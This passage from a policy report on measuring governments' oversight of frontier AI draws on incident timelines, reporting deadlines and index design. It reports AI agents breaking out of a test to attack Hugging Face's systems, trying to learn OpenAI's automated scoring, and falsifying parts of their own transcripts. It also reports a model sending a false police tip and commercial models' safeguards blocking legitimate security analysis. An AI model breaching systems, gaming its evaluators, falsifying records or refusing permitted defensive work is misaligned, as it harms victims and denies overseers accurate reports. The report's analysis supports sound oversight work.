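Whether this response was fast depends on which event counts as the start. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about five days of its start, which would meet the seven-day target. OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion to its own agents. But if the incident began with the messages on 12 May, OpenAI took 54 days to open a security incident. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company now accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". An assessor should decide in advance what counts as the start, and could reasonably report two figures, one from the first warning sign and one from the first harm.

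OpenAI would also score well on response time alone for the events of 5 and 6 July, because it noticed a problem and responded within a day. But the containment did not last, and the break-in began five days later. An assessor should record containment only after checking that the activity has not resumed. Similarly, in the later shutdown, staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, but did not shut down the last models until ten days after the alert.

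A seven-day target would be far too slow for incidents like this one. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one of Hugging Face's machines. Developers need a containment limit measured in minutes or hours, while an authority that coordinates warnings to other companies might reasonably have a day. There are still too few well-documented cases to say which limits are realistic, so for now publishing response times is more useful than grading them.

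#### The outside investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's estimate.

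The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scoring worked. They had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked, though only on a small scale, so investigators of future incidents can't assume that an AI system's own records are accurate. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and warn that these agents were often unreliable.

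OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. It also excluded its own response and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

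The steps in the response timeline that matter most for judging the company are therefore known only from its own account. For example, OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An outside team could test this by running the system on the original records, mixed with records of harmless work, and counting its correct warnings and false alarms.

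METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back. According to The Decoder, METR had called on AI companies in late July, about a month before it published its findings, to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

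#### What public authorities contributed

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in on its own systems, and OpenAI shut down its own models. Neither company credits a public authority with detecting or stopping the break-in. Both companies sent reports to law enforcement, but neither describes what law enforcement did with them. California's emergency office concluded that the state's reporting law did not apply, and lawsuits and investigations came later.

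In its first public statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) cited earlier tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The tests had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, were increasingly able to carry out long and complex hacking operations, but nobody used this warning to improve containment in time.

Anthropic may have learned quickly from OpenAI's incident. Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). An authority could measure whether lessons spread between companies by asking every frontier developer, within a few days of a serious incident, whether it has searched its records for similar behaviour and what it found.

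### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

| Step | Date | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends the tip | July, exact day – | Nobody at Anthropic |
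| The tip ends up marked as spam | – | – |
| Detection and notification of the police | About two months after the tip | Anthropic |
| Public disclosure | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Containment: no live internet access in internal evaluations | –, by 9 October | Anthropic |
| Test of whether the correction works | – | – |

The 7-1-7 target allows eight days for detection and notification together. Here they took about two months, more than seven times as long, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the actions as minimal, which seems fair for a tip that ended up as spam. But a small incident tests detection just as well as a large one, and the same delay could matter a great deal if a model had done something more harmful.

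The two cases also differ in how easily the victim could notice the incident. Hugging Face has a security team and software that looks for intruders, while a police force that receives a false tip has little reason to suspect an AI company's test. If victims detect most incidents, incidents will last longest where the victim cannot recognise them. An assessor should therefore count separately the incidents found first by the developer, the victim, an outside researcher and a public authority. The Next Web reported, for instance, that outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

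The police were the only public authority known to be involved in the case, mainly as a victim. Marking the tip as spam may have saved detectives time, but it did not reveal where the tip came from or prevent another one.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Both companies disclosed their incidents publicly, but voluntary disclosure is an unreliable basis for public oversight. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that what policymakers learned about the break-in depended on voluntary disclosure. It suggests that Congress ask whether OpenAI had internal rules for notifying governments and whether it followed them. OpenAI's plans for future incidents cover who decides on notifying affected parties, but that list of decisions does not mention public authorities.

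The table compares the main legal duties.

| Duty | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly those that have caused actual harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
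| EU, high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and the most serious disruption |

McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, lists California's deadlines for reporting incidents. The California Assembly says the report due within 24 hours goes to law enforcement. New York's standard deadline is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious harm. When the European Commission published draft guidance on the reporting duty for high-risk systems, it wrote that the duty would apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules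 for those systems.

A reporting deadline depends heavily on which event starts the countdown. The dates below are when a report on the OpenAI case would have been due if each rule had applied.

| Time allowed | Counting from 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident | Counting from 20 July, when it found the link to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
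| 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

A report on 8 or 10 July would have reached the authority before the break-in began. One on 20 July would have come a week after it ended, and every date in the last column falls after OpenAI had told the public. But an early report would have described only strange activity on an internal system, and most of the duties apply only once harm has occurred. Laws with that condition can help an authority investigate, but they give it little chance to prevent harm.

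Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models also matters here because, as The Next Web points out, the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was internal. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already available to customers, and this strengthens the case that the incident was reportable. That argument would not apply if only unreleased models had been involved.

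According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), providers of high-risk systems may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, but until they inform the authorities, they must not alter the system in ways that could hinder an investigation. Allowing incomplete reports makes short deadlines workable. The ban on changes can conflict with containment, since the quickest way to stop an agent may be to wipe the machine it runs on. An assessor should check whether the developer kept a copy of the evidence before making such changes.

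The public can see almost none of these reports. The EU has confirmed at least one, and California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. California's law exempts individual reports from the state's public records act. Secrecy may make companies more candid and protects details that attackers could use. But an authority could still publish how many reports it received, how many arrived on time and how many led it to contact the developer.

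### Why incident totals mislead

With so few official figures, most people rely on databases built from public reports. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These totals depend partly on press attention, as the OECD media monitor's do, and on how many people submit cases, so the 55% rise doesn't show how much harm grew.

A total also depends on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database, from which the AI Index takes its figures, groups news stories and company statements about the Hugging Face break-in under a single entry. This sensibly prevents a famous case from counting dozens of times. But the entry covers about 700 attacking agents and adds only one to the total, the same as a harmful answer from a single chatbot. Anthropic's October disclosure could count as one incident or as one for each website.

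Press-based databases and mandatory reports miss different things.

| | Press-based database | Mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Can include incidents that companies keep from the public | No | Yes |
| Can include incidents below the legal threshold | Yes | Usually not |
| What raises the total besides harm | More press attention, more submissions | Broader laws, better compliance |
| Who can check the entries | Anyone | Mostly the authority |
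| Hugging Face break-in | Included | Not reportable in California |

An authority can use the differences between the two lists to estimate how many incidents neither one contains. Biologists do something similar when they mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark:

*estimated total* = (*incidents in the database* × *incidents reported to the authority*) ÷ *incidents in both*

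Suppose a database has 30 serious incidents from one year, the authority was told of 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The authority was therefore told of 40% of the incidents in the database. If it was also told of 40% of all incidents, its 20 reports imply a total of 50. The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 are on neither.

The calculation works only if both lists use the same definition of an incident and if press coverage does not affect reporting. But a company is more likely to report an incident already in the news. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 50 would be closer to a minimum.

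Matching two lists also requires them to record similar facts. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 kinds of information about an incident, seven of which are mandatory. The European Commission says it wants its own reporting to follow the OECD's approach where possible. If other governments do the same, they could recognise when two of them have received reports about the same incident and avoid counting it twice.

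Countries that adopt a common incident form may still set different thresholds for reporting, and companies may still not fill it in. Even if countries agree on what to record, the yearly number of incidents is not a good measure of danger. The time from the first warning sign to containment is more informative, as is the share of incidents that the developer found first.

### Exercises

An authority that has never handled a serious AI incident has no response times to measure. It can instead hold an exercise in which officials respond to an invented emergency. WHO held one called Polaris II in April 2026. In the first Polaris exercise, a year earlier, more than 15 countries spent two days practising their response to a fictional virus.

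Governments have begun to run exercises for AI incidents. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. In January 2025 the agency published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The guide is useful, but it does not show how quickly the agency could act on a real report.

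A more demanding exercise could use the Hugging Face case with the names changed. Officials would first learn that a developer had found unusual activity after an outage, and would have to decide whom to call and what to ask. They would later learn that agents had reached the internet and that another company had found an intruder. The organisers would record when officials asked the developer to stop the test, when they warned other companies, and whether they had the legal power to do either.

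Exercises like this are a good way to expose practical gaps. If California had rehearsed a breakout during a test, officials might have discovered before July that their reporting law did not cover it. Hugging Face discovered a different gap during the real intrusion, when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. An authority could find out in an afternoon whether its own investigators have a suitable model ready.

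The results need careful interpretation because participants usually know the date and have cleared their diaries. Suppose officials take two hours to warn other developers in an announced exercise and 11 hours in an unannounced one that starts on a Saturday night. The two-hour figure measures what they can do when ready, while the 11-hour figure is probably closer to how long they would take in an emergency.

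Even an unannounced exercise starts when the organisers send the first message, so it leaves out the step that took longest in the police case. It can't show whether a developer would notice an incident or report it promptly when its reputation is at stake. To test detection, the developer would have to let outsiders plant harmless but suspicious behaviour in its systems without warning the staff who monitor those systems. If staff found seven of ten planted cases, the authority would have a rough detection rate, but only for the kinds of behaviour the outsiders planted.

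An exercise also improves nothing unless somebody acts on its findings. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe one. Much of the recommended work was still unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. An assessor should therefore ask an authority for the list of problems found in its last exercise and count how many it has since fixed and tested again.

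## Combining the indicators without hiding the gaps

Once an assessor has scored a country on model evaluation, compute visibility, enforcement and incident response, people will soon ask for a single number. The method of combining the scores can matter as much as the scores. In the table, Country A tests models well and knows where the computing power is but can barely enforce anything or respond to an incident, while Country B is mediocre in all four areas.

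| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 90 | 50 |
| Compute visibility | 90 | 50 |
| Enforcement | 10 | 50 |
| Incident response | 10 | 50 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **50** | **50** |
| **Geometric mean** | **30** | **50** |
| **Minimum** | **10** | **50** |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the four scores divided by four, and it gives the two countries the same result. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the scores' product, so very low scores reduce it sharply. The minimum is the lowest score. If Country A raised its enforcement score from 10 to 90, its minimum would still be 10.

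### When strength in one area makes up for weakness in another

An arithmetic mean assumes that ten extra points on one capacity fully replace ten lost on another. This is reasonable when two capacities do the same job. If electricity records and whistleblowers each independently reveal half of all undeclared training runs, an authority with both will discover 75% of them. Better electricity records can make up for a lack of whistleblowers.

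The four capacities mostly depend on one another. As with arms inspections, finding a danger achieves little if nobody acts on it. Country A's authority would know about many dangers but could do little about them.

A country can still make up for some gaps. It can use a partner's test results, and a fast response to incidents can limit the harm from a model that testers misjudged. Relying on a partner for enforcement is harder, because a foreign authority acts under its own laws and for its own reasons.

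*Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) builds this kind of dependence into a measure of countries' productive capacity. It gives each country an AI bonus equal to its technological opportunity multiplied by the quality of its AI regulation, both scored from 0 to 1. A country that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets a bonus of 9%, while a country that scores 0.5 on both gets 25%. But Shin found no statistical support for the two factors reinforcing each other, and presents the multiplication as a planning rule. Anyone who uses a geometric mean or a minimum for AI oversight also has to defend the choice by argument, because no data yet show which formula best predicts harm.

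### Varying the weights

An assessor should test how much a result depends on choices that others could reasonably have made differently. One simple test is to try all 84 sets of weights that use steps of 10% and give each capacity at least 10%.

| Method | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 34 | 16 | 34 |
| Geometric mean | 7 | 0 | 77 |
| Minimum (weights have no effect) | 0 | 0 | 84 |

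Depending on the weights, Country A's arithmetic mean ranges from 26 to 74, while B's is always 50, so whoever sets the weights decides which country ranks higher. The geometric mean puts A ahead only if evaluation and compute visibility together receive 80% of the weight, which would be hard to justify.

Shin ran a larger test with 27 combinations of rules and found that the results were stable. This kind of test can still miss a problem that all the rules share, such as a poor indicator.

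A change of method can also alter past results. India ranked 130th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, with a score of 55.27. The Center for Global Development pointed out that the Bank's website later gave India's score for that year as 56.05, because the Bank had recalculated it by a different method. An assessor who recalculates earlier scores should keep the originals available.

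### Rules for missing evidence

Assessors often record a zero when they find no evidence of a capacity. This confuses several situations that call for different responses.

| Label | When to use it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The law or the authority itself confirms that the capacity does not exist | 0 |
| Confidential | The authority has the information but will not publish it | 0–100, unless a trusted reviewer can narrow the range |
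| Not found | The assessor searched named sources and found nothing | 0–100 |
| Not searched | Nobody has looked properly | 0–100 |

Suppose a country scores 70 for evaluation, 60 for enforcement and 50 for incident response, but keeps its compute records secret. Entering a zero for compute gives an arithmetic mean of 45 and a minimum of 0. Leaving compute out gives a mean of 60, which amounts to assuming that the missing score equals the average of the other three. Because the missing score could be anywhere from 0 to 100, the result should be reported as a mean between 45 and 70 and a minimum between 0 and 50. If a reviewer with access to the records confirms that the score is between 40 and 80, the mean narrows to 55–65 and the minimum to 40–50.

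A country could benefit from secrecy if readers looked only at the upper end of its range. An assessor can prevent this by crediting the country with meeting a standard only when the lower end of its range meets it, which gives the country a reason to let a reviewer in.

### One score or four

The best argument for a single score is that people notice it. *Doing Business* rated the rules for companies in 190 countries and combined ten of its indicators into an overall ranking, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Bank staff argued in 2005 that a single rank creates pressure to reform, since "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

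Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), who quote that argument in *The Power of Ranking*, found that the index got nearly twice as many media mentions from 2010 to 2017 as seven rivals combined. They also asked 150 American investment professionals about an unnamed country, giving them all the same economic facts. Those told it ranked 30th were more willing to recommend investing there than those told it ranked 130th, by over a point on a seven-point scale.

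A profile that lists all four scores attracts less attention than a single total, and a government can quote its best score and leave out the rest. But a minister who sees only the total cannot tell what to fix, and Country A could advertise its total of 50 even though its enforcement hardly works.

Public ratings can put pressure on governments without averaging indicators into a single score. Since 2001 the US State Department has placed countries in tiers according to how well they fight human trafficking, and in 2004 it added a watch list just above the bottom tier. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons studied which countries made trafficking a crime between 2000 and 2011. Countries in the State Department's report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so in a given year as countries outside it. Countries on the watch list were almost five times as likely, and those in the bottom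 tier were seven to eight times as likely. Even countries in the top tier were about three times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to stay there.

The countries the State Department criticised tended to have worse civil liberties and weaker rule of law, which should make reform less likely, so it does not seem to have chosen easy cases. But Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics cannot prove causation. The rater was also a superpower whose ratings could affect foreign aid, so a university or think tank that rates AI oversight should expect a weaker response.

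The study measured whether countries passed laws, not whether they enforced them. A public rating of AI oversight might produce more reporting laws without more reports, so an assessor who wants governments to improve their results has to rate those results. Publishing all four scores, with a minimum for each, would keep the clear threshold that seems to have made the watch list effective, and would prevent a high average from hiding a failing score.

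### How *Doing Business* ended

*Doing Business* was influential because it attracted attention, which also made it worth manipulating. In autumn 2017 the World Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained that their country's ranking did not reflect its reforms. The draft of the next edition showed China falling from 78th to 85th.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by lawyers the Bank hired to investigate, describes what followed. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team to calculate China's position with Hong Kong's data added, which would have put it 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. The team also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's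 scores, but that would have helped other countries too. The team's leaders then changed three of China's data points, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes, which raised its score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th.

The investigators concluded that Kim's aides and Georgieva had pressured the team. They found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Taiwan News reported that Georgieva, who by then led the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings.

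In the 2020 edition, staff also changed data so that Saudi Arabia would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved countries, and left out reforms by Azerbaijan that the team had confirmed. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the report covered, so the Bank had an interest in showing that its advice worked.

This happened despite a formal checking process. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* describes a three-layer review of the data, but management learned of the irregularities only when team members reported them in June 2020. The World Bank then paused the report and discontinued it on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

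Governments can also game an index without anyone falsifying data. By 2015, more than 50 countries had reform committees that used the *Doing Business* indicators. Doshi and colleagues found that these countries climbed about 1.03 places in the rankings for each reform, compared with 0.55 for other countries. The committees may have chosen better reforms, or merely reforms that counted for more in the rankings. Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test, but do not judge the quality of the reforms. They also cite a study that found the rankings, which were based on formal laws, had little to do with what companies experienced.

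### Safeguards against gaming

No single safeguard deals with both pressure from inside an organisation and governments that optimise for the score.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Pressure from managers who benefit from the result | Assessors may favour their own governments or future clients |
| Published evidence | Unexplained changes to the data | Many defensible judgements may all favour the same country |
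| Changing test items | Preparing only for familiar questions | Scores from different years become harder to compare |
| Recorded results | Earning credit for unused laws | Serious events are rare, and officials may stop recording bad ones |

Machen and colleagues recommended independent audits, public access to the underlying data, and keeping draft rankings inside the team. Publishing the data might not have exposed the changes to China's score, because the team's leaders deliberately looked for answers that were open to "reasonable question". For example, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law on secured loans. A dated log of changes, by contrast, would have shown three answers moving in China's favour after the team had approved the final report.

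Changing the problems in a test can show how much of an improvement comes from familiarity with them. If officials score 60% in an exercise one year, then 80% on the same problems and 62% on new ones of equal difficulty the next year, about 18 of the 20 points they gained probably come from familiarity.

The scoring rules should stay fixed and public even if the items are secret. For the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*, a senior manager brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He maintained that the change made the report more accurate, but admitted he might have been wrong not to tell member countries first.

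Recorded results of AI oversight are the hardest of these indicators to fake, especially when a company or victim can confirm the dates, so they should carry the most weight wherever enough cases exist.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect, so it matters more whether they could withstand harm from AI built elsewhere. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term protection, such as training cybersecurity staff or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

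A trial of the framework on Australia, which does not develop frontier models, covered the risk that people use AI in cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

| Group | Findings for Australia |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 97% internet penetration; 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | A national cyber response centre that works around the clock; concerns that medical stockpiles are too small |
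| Adaptive capacity | Only 15% of government bodies met required cybersecurity practices in 2024; no duty to screen synthetic DNA before sale |

Australia could fix most of these weaknesses without any AI company's cooperation. A compute visibility score would have been much less useful to its government.

Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable data for other countries. Several of their figures come from the Global Health Security Index, whose ability to predict countries' results in the pandemic is disputed. They left out the risk that people lose control of AI because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. They also found no documented government use of AI incident databases, a result that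 belongs under "not found" rather than "absent".

For a country that has neither frontier developers nor large data centres, it is better to measure resilience first. Countries that host data centres for foreign developers or have developers of their own need measures of both oversight and resilience, because oversight can fail. An assessor should keep the two results separate, since well-stocked hospitals do not help an authority stop a dangerous model. Levy Yeyati suggests a similar division for readiness indices, with a common core for all countries and separate modules for different priorities.

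### From countries to the world

Averaging countries' scores would not show how well the world oversees frontier AI, because a few countries host nearly all the developers. A better measure counts developers:

*world coverage* = (frontier developers answerable to at least one authority that meets all four minimums) ÷ (all frontier developers)

A developer is answerable to an authority that has legal power over its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. A voluntary agreement is not enough. The four invented authorities below must score at least 50 on each capacity.

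| Authority | Evaluation | Compute visibility | Enforcement | Incident response | Meets all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 70 | 55 | Yes |
| Q | 90 | 40 | 30 | 60 | No |
| R | 50 | Confidential | 70 | 60 | Unknown |
| S | 40 | 70 | 80 | 50 | No |

The world has ten frontier developers:

| Answerable to | Developers | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| P only | 2 | Yes |
| P and Q | 1 | Yes |
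| Q only | 3 | No |
| Q and R | 1 | Unknown |
| R only | 1 | Unknown |
| Q and S | 1 | No |
| Nobody | 1 | No |

Three developers are covered and two might be, so world coverage is between 30% and 50%. If the rule required only an average of 50, Q and S would pass as well, and coverage would appear to be 80–90%. The three developers that answer only to Q would then count as covered, although Q can hardly enforce anything.

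The developer that answers to both Q and S is a difficult case. Together, the authorities meet every minimum, since Q is good at testing and S can see the compute and enforce the law. They should count as one authority only if they have a working arrangement to share evidence and act on it. Including this developer would raise coverage to 40–60%.

The level of the minimum matters too. Coverage is 40–60% with a minimum of 40, because S then passes. With a minimum of 60 it is zero, because P fails on incident response and R on evaluation. An assessor should publish the result for several minimums, and define each one in concrete terms. For example, an authority might have to:

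- test 80% of a developer's frontier models before release, with adequate time
- know the location, operator and use of 70% of the relevant compute
- take formal action on at least half of known violations
- warn other developers within a day of learning about a serious incident

### Profiles of the EU, the US, the UK and China

The profile below covers early December 2026. It gives evidence rather than scores because the evidence is too thin to support a scale from 0 to 100. "Not searched" means nobody searched systematically for the capacity when preparing this comparison, so it may well exist.

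| | EU | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model evaluation** | Legal power to evaluate models; 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. Tests completed: not searched | Small federal centre that no longer publishes its research. Terms of voluntary testing: confidential as of September | More than 100 technical staff; tested at least one of 11 recent models before release. Full share: not found | Network of existing institutions. Its own staff, budget and tests: not searched |
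| **Compute visibility** | Training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Share of compute known: not searched | Export licences, including for some remote use; California threshold of 10²⁶. Share known: not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| **Enforcement** | Fines possible since August; requests sent to more than 30 companies; no decision on the summer's break-ins | California has sued OpenAI, with no ruling yet; the federal accord is voluntary | Not searched | Action on more than 3,500 AI products in 2025. Share involving frontier developers: not searched |
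| **Incident response** | Duty to report; at least one report received. Date of that report: confidential | Three states require reports. Number California has received: confidential | Not searched | Not searched |

The UK and China have the most gaps because the search for evidence focused elsewhere, so the gaps do not show that British and Chinese authorities do less. An assessor who reads Chinese and knows China's regulators could probably fill several of the empty cells quickly.

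The American column combines a federal testing centre, a federal export control agency and several states. California can sue a developer but does not run the testing centre, which cannot fine anyone. California and the centre resemble Q and S in the invented world, and would count together only if they shared evidence and acted on it.

None of the four columns has enough evidence to show that an authority meets all four suggested minimums. The lower bound on world coverage for the eight frontier developers in the earlier example is therefore zero. The upper bound is 100%, because all eight could be under an adequate authority if every unknown turned out favourably.

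The EU could narrow this range the most, since its AI Act already applies to the models that the five American developers sell there. To do so, the AI Office would have to publish how many models it has tested, how long it had for each test and how much of the developers' compute it can account for. Even then, the five developers would count as answerable only if the courts agree with the Commission that the Act covers models before their release.
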